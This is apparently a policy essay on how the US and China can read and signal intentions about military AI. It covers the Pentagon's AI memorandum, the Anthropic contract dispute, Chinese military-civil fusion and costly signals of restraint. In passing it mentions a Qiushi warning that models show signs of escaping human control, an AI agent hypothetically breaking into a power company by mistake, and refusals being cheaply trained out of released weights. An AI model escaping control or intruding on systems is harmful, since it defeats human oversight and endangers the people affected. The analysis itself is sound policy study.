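In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His public memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), uses the Trump administration's name for the department. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. New commercial models were to reach military users within 30 days of public release. A new board could waive any requirement not written in law. Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people intend.

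These orders are better evidence than a speech, because officials have to act on them. They show that the department wants to lead in military AI, from campaign planning to drone swarms, and that it gives safety reviewers little power to slow it down. They are weak evidence of a plan to subdue every rival, because a defense secretary who only feared falling behind China could have written much the same memorandum, including the word "dominance". Some of the projects are in a classified annex, and a suspicious reader in Beijing will probably assume the worst about them.

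The funding is evidence against state command. The department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $800 million in total, while Hegseth, in his memorandum, counts on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in American AI. The armed forces are therefore a fairly small customer of the leading companies.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The AI companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence and automated decision-making. One later contract covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so they are better evidence of how closely the companies work with the military than of what the military plans to do.

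The Pentagon wanted a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). This term is easy to misread, because a government might want such a model either to do something its suppliers would object to or to give army engineers a chatbot that will discuss explosives. The request would reveal more if it named the particular refusals the Pentagon wanted removed.

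The dispute with Anthropic provides stronger evidence, because it was expensive for both sides. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and when talks failed it declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model.

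A department willing to replace its only supplier cares a lot about being free to act as it chooses. It may plan to do what Anthropic wanted to forbid, or it may only object to a vendor making rules for the armed forces. A foreign observer can learn more from the dispute about who controls the American program. A company refused the military's terms and then sued, which would be hard to explain if the government commanded the whole program. But the government also punished the company, and competitors were ready to take over the work, so one company's refusal could delay a military project but probably not stop it.

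Military practice still lagged Hegseth's ambitions. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Hegseth had planned the portal for three million military and civilian staff. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents. A rival that relied on the memorandum would have overestimated American readiness.

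### A centralized national project

A single government project to build the most powerful AI would be a more dramatic sign than any of these contracts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. The proposal is weak evidence of the government's intentions, because the commission cannot fund such a project or give orders to companies, and many proposals made in Washington are never adopted.

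The nearest existing program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, which leaves its aims ambiguous because the department runs both civilian science laboratories and the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. In his memorandum, Hegseth also tells the military to use the mission's computing platform. Still, the mission works with private AI companies and has not absorbed them.

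*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what full centralization might involve. The president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control who receives computing power. This could amount to a ban on training the largest models outside the project. Lawyers dispute whether a president could go this far without Congress or the courts. A rival could watch for signs such as orders under the act, private companies losing access to chips, and well-known researchers leaving for government sites.

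Even then, the project's purpose would be open to dispute. A government might centralize AI to win a race, or because it thought companies could not protect dangerous models from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model, and a division that would develop ways to verify international limits on AI. A government intent on dominance would have good reason to avoid such a board, which might stop the project just short of success. An advisory board would be weaker evidence of the government's aims, since leaders could ignore it. Observers should therefore check whether the board's power is set in law and whether the board has ever used it.

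Other American laws restrain the use of AI less than they first appear to. The president must normally report a covert action to the congressional intelligence committees before it begins, but Patell and Guest point out that in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can report it to just eight members of Congress. The president can also delay the report. A foreign government therefore cannot count on Congress to prevent a sudden attack, although these exceptions are not evidence of a plan to use them.

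### China by the same list

In its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Chinese Communist Party called for spreading AI throughout the economy and building advanced combat capabilities faster. Chinese plans regularly cover both the economy and defense, so finding the two goals in one document is not evidence of a secret bid for dominance. Even so, researchers at RAND (2026) describe "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations, as one of Xi Jinping's top priorities. It supports the Chinese military's aim of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

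Under military-civil fusion, Beijing has encouraged its armed forces and state-owned arms manufacturers to work more closely with civilian companies, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Beijing also has more ways to influence private companies than Washington does. Kot's indicators of this influence include party organizations inside companies, special government shares with veto rights, and loans on easy terms. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support national intelligence work.

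All this makes civilian AI in China a more plausible reserve for the military, but it does not show what the companies want. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk than Anthropic did by publicly refusing its own military's terms, so a reluctant company is about as likely to stay silent as an enthusiastic one. The robot manufacturer Unitree did not reply when reporters asked about its military work, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

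The best public evidence of what the Chinese military wants comes from its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. The military asked for software to improve sensors, combine data from different sources and help commanders make decisions, for use in every domain of warfare. False requests would waste money and confuse suppliers, so these are probably genuine. But they show only what procurement offices hope to buy, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public requests.

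The American and Chinese militaries are seeking quite similar AI tools. Hegseth's projects also include AI for managing battles and supporting decisions, and for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A military trying to catch up and one trying to dominate would both want these tools. An observer would learn more from a request that only one of them would make, such as software for finding and destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces at once.

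Open release is the feature of China's program that fits least well with a secret bid. Chinese companies often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A state preparing to surprise its rivals would be reluctant to let them study a model so close to its best work. But China might be holding back something better, and open release also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers.

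Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max model in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). One company's decision to sell access has an obvious commercial explanation. If every leading Chinese company stopped releasing weights in the same month, including those with the most to gain from openness, a government order would be much more likely.

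The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so a misleading essay would do some harm at home, which makes this one better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats. But a government that feared losing control would publish such an essay, and so would one that hoped to persuade the leading American companies to slow down. Rules that stopped a Chinese company from training a model it wanted to train would help show that the fear was real.

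### How each side interprets the other

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a doctoral dissertation by the political scientist Wenquan Xiao, studies the Chinese military's reaction. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which combines comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without a particular event. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's win. Xiao also found that the researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao concludes that they saw private companies' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

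A Chinese analyst would have had some reason to take AlphaGo as evidence of American military plans. Chinese strategists saw its victory as a sign that AI could one day help command armies, as Lawfare describes, and a government can buy what its companies invent. But DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, was a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and it had not built the program for the US government. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. The analyst would have been wrong about Google at the time. The judgment has proved more accurate as a forecast of capabilities, since Google's Gemini now runs on the Pentagon's portal.

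AlphaGo's share of the reaction is harder to determine. In late 2014, the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. The White House published two reports on AI later in 2016. The synthetic control method can remove a general trend, but it has more trouble separating the effect of one event from the effects of others that reach the same researchers around the same time.

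*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* gives a similar picture from a smaller sample of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022. Ninety of them mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The most cited article was about AlphaGo. Many Chinese strategists took the 2016 White House reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and Beijing issued its own national plan the following year. The articles' writers were mostly worried about falling behind. They were mostly enthusiasts, since the study selected articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. None of them spoke officially for the Chinese military.

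American analysts make a similar simplification, and the same study criticizes them for describing China's AI strategy as a geopolitical master plan directed from the top. Much of the activity is less orderly. More than 4,350 new semiconductor companies appeared in China in the first two months of 2021, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions*. Government enthusiasm can set off such a rush, but nobody could closely direct so many companies.

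Kot finds that beliefs about China's organization affected American policy. For years Washington approved exports of dual-use technology to civilian customers in China and refused those that would directly strengthen its military. As officials came to believe they could no longer separate civilian customers from the military, they moved toward restricting the whole country, including through the controls on advanced chips of October 2022. The evidence comes from a single case, and Kot uses the strictness of export controls to measure how threatened Washington felt. Washington might have tightened the controls simply because China was growing stronger. The two explanations probably overlap, since the military uses of civilian technology matter more when a rival's army is catching up.

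### Taking one part for the whole

These errors all arise when an observer sees one part of an AI program clearly and assumes that the other parts share its aims. A program includes companies that want customers, ministries that want growth, and armed forces that want better weapons. For example, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic did not. A foreign analyst who had read only the department's memorandum would have described a different American program from one who had read only the company's terms.

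The problem is older than AI. On January 11, 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first test flight while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing to meet President Hu Jintao. According to the lawyer Kim Kyung-jin (2026), Hu and the civilian officials present seemed not to know about the flight when Gates mentioned it. If they did not know, an analyst who took the flight as a message from Hu was mistaken. But Hu may have been pretending, in which case the flight was a message.

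Searching for worrying signs makes this error more likely. Suppose a program has eight parts, and each has a 15% chance of doing something alarming if national leaders are not seeking dominance and a 60% chance if they are. If an observer chose one part in advance and found it alarming, the likelihood ratio would be 4, which would raise the estimated probability that leaders are seeking dominance from 10% to 31%. But an observer who searched all eight parts would have a 73% chance of finding at least one alarming part even if leaders were not seeking dominance. Knowing only that the search had found something should therefore raise the estimate from 10% to just 13%.

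If five of the eight parts were alarming and the parts were independent, the estimate would rise to 92%. But they are often linked, since an increase in the defense budget could produce new contracts, more secret work and a wave of hiring within a year. All the numbers are invented to illustrate why an analyst should report how many places they looked as well as what they found.

It helps to ask who made the decision behind each sign and who could have overruled it. A request from a Chinese procurement office shows what that office wants. If a company gave half its chips to the army and lost its customers, while the finance ministry paid for the loss, several organizations with different interests would have had to cooperate, which would be much better evidence of a national plan.

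Observers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a divided program will stay divided. The Defense Production Act and China's intelligence law both give governments ways to compel reluctant companies to cooperate. A hostile government could also leave its companies independent while their openness was useful, then take control of them in a crisis. A program's present organization is therefore better evidence of what its leaders are doing now than of what they would do in a war.

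## Which signs of restraint in AI would be hard to fake

A government could take over its AI companies in a crisis, so a worried rival will look for actions the government takes now that a state planning to dominate others would avoid. A state can show military restraint by destroying tanks or giving up bases, but AI has few obvious equivalents.

In 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner. The brief looks for hard-to-fake signs of restraint by sorting possible AI commitments by Quek's four kinds of cost. A public promise to test models before release ties a government's hands, because breaking it would be embarrassing. Building test centers is a sunk cost. Keeping accounts of how data centers use their AI chips is an installment cost, because the work is ongoing. Investing in models whose workings people can interpret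 is a reducible cost, because it is expensive at first but may pay off later.

The brief also looked at companies. Anthropic had held back its first Claude chatbot until another company released a similar product. CSET counted the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought the delay made Anthropic's safety promises more believable. It was less impressed by OpenAI's published report on GPT-4's risks, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already set off a rush among competitors, including Google, which created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism more notable.

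Commitments of this kind have not lasted well. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their safety measures, a requirement similar to the registration rules that CSET listed among sunk costs. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warned in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that Donald Trump intended to reverse the order if elected. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

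In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that lets it release models it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones, according to TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Anthropic had also held back the first Claude only until a competitor released a model, but the new policy ended the company's promise to pause alone if necessary.

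In April Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected technology partners because it was so good at hacking, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, objects that Anthropic put it on general sale about two months later with some safeguards added, after the company's valuation had jumped. The delay probably lost Anthropic some sales and gave its partners time to fix flaws, so it is fair evidence that the company took the danger seriously. It would have reassured a foreign government much less, because for two months Anthropic and its partners had a hacking tool that nobody else could buy.

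### Why paying in advance fails

If the United States were on its way to a decisive strategic advantage through AI, a rival that expected to lose its independence might start a preventive war while it still could. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would respect other countries' sovereignty even if it had the power to end it. They call this policy "restraint".

In the model, the rival attacks unless it sees a convincing signal. Suppose each side would lose 10 units in a war, and a hostile United States would gain 50 from using its advantage later. A benign United States would give up as many as 10 units to send a signal that prevented the war. A hostile one would give up as many as 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. A hostile state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a benign state would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing one.

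In Kydd's model of reassurance, first-round cooperation is harder to fake because a hostile player who cooperates gives up an immediate gain. A state that does not yet have a decisive advantage gives up very little by leaving its rivals alone, so this restraint is weaker evidence of its intentions.

Some kinds of cost would change what a hostile state does once it has the advantage, and others would not. The figures below use the same example.

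| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Would it stop a hostile state? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | At the start, whatever it does later | No |
| **Installment** | Later, whatever it does | No |
| **Tied hands** | Only if it uses its advantage to attack | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| **Reducible** | At the start, but it recovers the money by holding back | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

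A penalty of 50 works without revealing a government's aims. Benign and hostile governments would both accept it and hold back, so the rival would not need to know which one it faced. Patell and Guest find that a penalty can also show which kind a government is, but only if a hostile government would rather fight the preventive war than leave its advantage unused. In the example, that would take a penalty of at least 60.

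The usual penalties for breaking a promise are probably far too small. As with other reassurances, voters may not punish a leader for breaking one, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries normally respond by refusing to deal with the state later, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country that could prosper peacefully would lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

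The model measures only what a signal costs, so it understates the value of some installment costs. A rival would learn very little from the expense of the chip-use accounts that CSET suggested, but inspectors could learn a lot by reading them.

### When power and aims shift

Patell and Guest describe further obstacles. A signal sent now has to hold in a future where the sender is much stronger, and how the United States behaves while other countries can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. A financial deposit would also become a weaker guarantee, since one worth 1% of the American economy today would be worth only 0.1% if AI made the economy ten times larger.

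The second obstacle is that aims shift, as Rosato also argues. A new president might be more aggressive, or the same president might become so as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest add this to their model by giving a restrained government some probability *p* of turning aggressive before it has the advantage. The rival holds off from war only if:

*p ≤ cost of a preventive war / loss from being dominated*

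If the rival would lose 10 from the war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 10% chance that American aims will change. At the invented rate of 3% a year used earlier for a benign neighbor, that chance would pass 10% in the fourth year.

This objection is strongest against signals that work by revealing aims. It is weaker against penalties, because a penalty large enough to stop a hostile government would also stop a benign one that later turned hostile, unless its expected gain had grown. A large penalty is therefore more reassuring to a rival worried about the next president than good evidence about the current president's aims.

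### Taking the option away

A state's promise is most reliable when the state can no longer break it. Patell and Guest call steps that remove the option of breaking it "foreclosure guarantees". For example, a government could ensure that its AI models lack the abilities needed for dominance, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or that the models would refuse to use those abilities even if an official told them to.

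One starting point would be model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the model respect other countries' sovereignty. They would also add a public process for changing the text, audits whenever anyone removed the rule, and tight limits on who could use a model without it. Officials could still get around these safeguards, but they would need more people to cooperate and would leave more evidence.

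Turning such a rule into a guarantee is much harder. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would also need proof that no secret model existed. Even a model that refused all military work might help invent a material or machine that the army could use, or help build a successor without the rule. A rule that survived every later generation of models would prevent such a successor, but it could also make a mistake permanent.

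A more familiar proposal is for the US president to appoint people with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, particularly to the posts that oversee the most secret weapons. This is fairly weak evidence of restraint, since foreigners may not know those records and the next president can replace the appointees. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but the wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no troops and end within hours.

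The more speculative proposals would create penalties large enough to make a promise credible. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. The assets could not be returned on a fixed date, because a US government that planned to attack would wait until it had them back. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely while the arrangement lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

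Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a number that would deter a hostile government might be more than Congress would approve. A state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike two targets at once. To account for economic growth, Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

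They also consider weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, and switches that would disable American data centers if the United States struck first. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. Stopping a weapon from working inside a certain territory would be simpler, because a weapon's location is much easier to establish than who started a war.

Patell and Guest expect each of the nearer-term measures to be inadequate alone. Without major technical breakthroughs, they doubt that even the whole package would fully reassure a rival that was sure both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against the rival. They think it very unlikely that Washington would accept the speculative measures today, and are not sure that it should. Some signals could also backfire by suggesting that new weapons were close. Patell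 and Guest do not claim that restraint is better than the alternatives, such as keeping the two countries' AI capabilities in balance.

The case for modest measures is stronger when the rival is unsure. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to end the rival's independence. Together, these put the chance of the worst outcome at 10%, the threshold in the earlier example. If several modest measures lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 30%, the chance of the worst outcome would fall to 6%, and the rival would have less reason to go to war.

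### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have so far chosen much easier steps. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In its account of the meeting, China was vaguer about the dialogue but affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

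According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This went further than the two governments' 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes Bessent more fully as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military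 actions". He did not define "major", and neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out.

Outsiders would have great trouble checking a promise that a human will approve every strike. A satellite can photograph the damage from a drone strike but can't show whether an officer approved it. Even if one did, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour has little control over each decision. Records of who approved what would help, but a government could alter them, and showing the real ones would reveal how it chooses targets. It could also remove the human step later by changing its software.

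*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) examines similar pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India never to use nuclear weapons first. It finds that rivals believed these pledges only when relations were already fairly good or when the state's forces could not have broken them. The United States and China are rivals, and both could probably break the Shenzhen understanding, so there is little reason to expect either to be reassured by it. A Chinese analyst would also remember that the Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's contract term against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The refusal is compatible with the pledge, but it reveals more because the United States gave up more to make it.

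Brundage suggests ways to make such claims easier to check. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence, and governments could track AI chips closely enough to rule out large secret projects. An international fund could reward people who expose false claims, for example by reporting that a military has dropped the human approval it promised. Rewards would make lying riskier for a state that needs many people to keep the secret, though they would be less effective where an informer's family might be punished. Brundage thinks militaries may eventually test one another's AI systems, much as American and Soviet scientists once tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. But proving good intentions decisively may require a state to give up more freedom of action than it is willing to.

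### The case for confidence-building

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September steps should be judged as something closer to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. They are not arms control, because they do not slow either country's AI development, change the balance between them, or include any means of enforcement or verification. Both governments have reason to want confidence-building measures. They are competing hard over military AI, but both worry about its role in nuclear decisions, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation.

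Lonergan's standard is fairer for the incident channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick explanation could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack, even if neither government trusted the other's long-term aims. But a hostile state could use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident, so an explanation would be worth more if it came with technical evidence and help in stopping the intrusion.

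How the two sides use the channel will be better evidence than their agreement to create it. A government would be giving something up if it reported an embarrassing failure before the other side had noticed. Even then, an observer should not read too much into the report. Lawfare notes that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine. The notices were good evidence that Moscow wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but not that it was content with the existing borders.

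### A company that weakens its own model

A company can give up something more tangible than a government does by making a pledge. Suppose a Chinese developer removes material on cyberattacks from a model's training to limit misuse, which lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The developer's previous model scored 30%.

This would modestly disadvantage the developer and customers who wanted the model for legitimate security work. The model would fail twice as many of the test's tasks as it would have otherwise, but keep five-sixths of its improvement over the previous model. The developer might also gain customers who would be nervous about using a model known for hacking.

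Outsiders could check part of the developer's account. If the developer published the model's weights, anyone with enough computers could repeat the test and see whether the model scored about 80%. They could not check the 90% score, which would come from an unpublished version, so they would have to take the company's word for how much it gave up. Someone with the weights could also train the model on attack material. That would take more effort than removing a refusal, since the person would have to supply the missing material, but a government's hackers would have plenty.

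The removal would be some evidence that the developer cared about misuse, or at least about its reputation for preventing it. A company that cared about neither would have little reason to release a weaker model when buyers compare scores.

If a Chinese developer removed material useful for cyberattacks from the training data of a model it released publicly, that would be almost no evidence about the Chinese state's intentions. A government that wanted AI for cyberattacks could privately obtain a version trained on that material, and might prefer that foreigners had only the weaker public one. A benign government would have no reason to object either, so the removal would be about as likely under both. Beijing would reveal more about its aims if it required every Chinese developer to remove such material, applied the rule to models it buys for its armed forces, and let foreign inspectors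 test those models.
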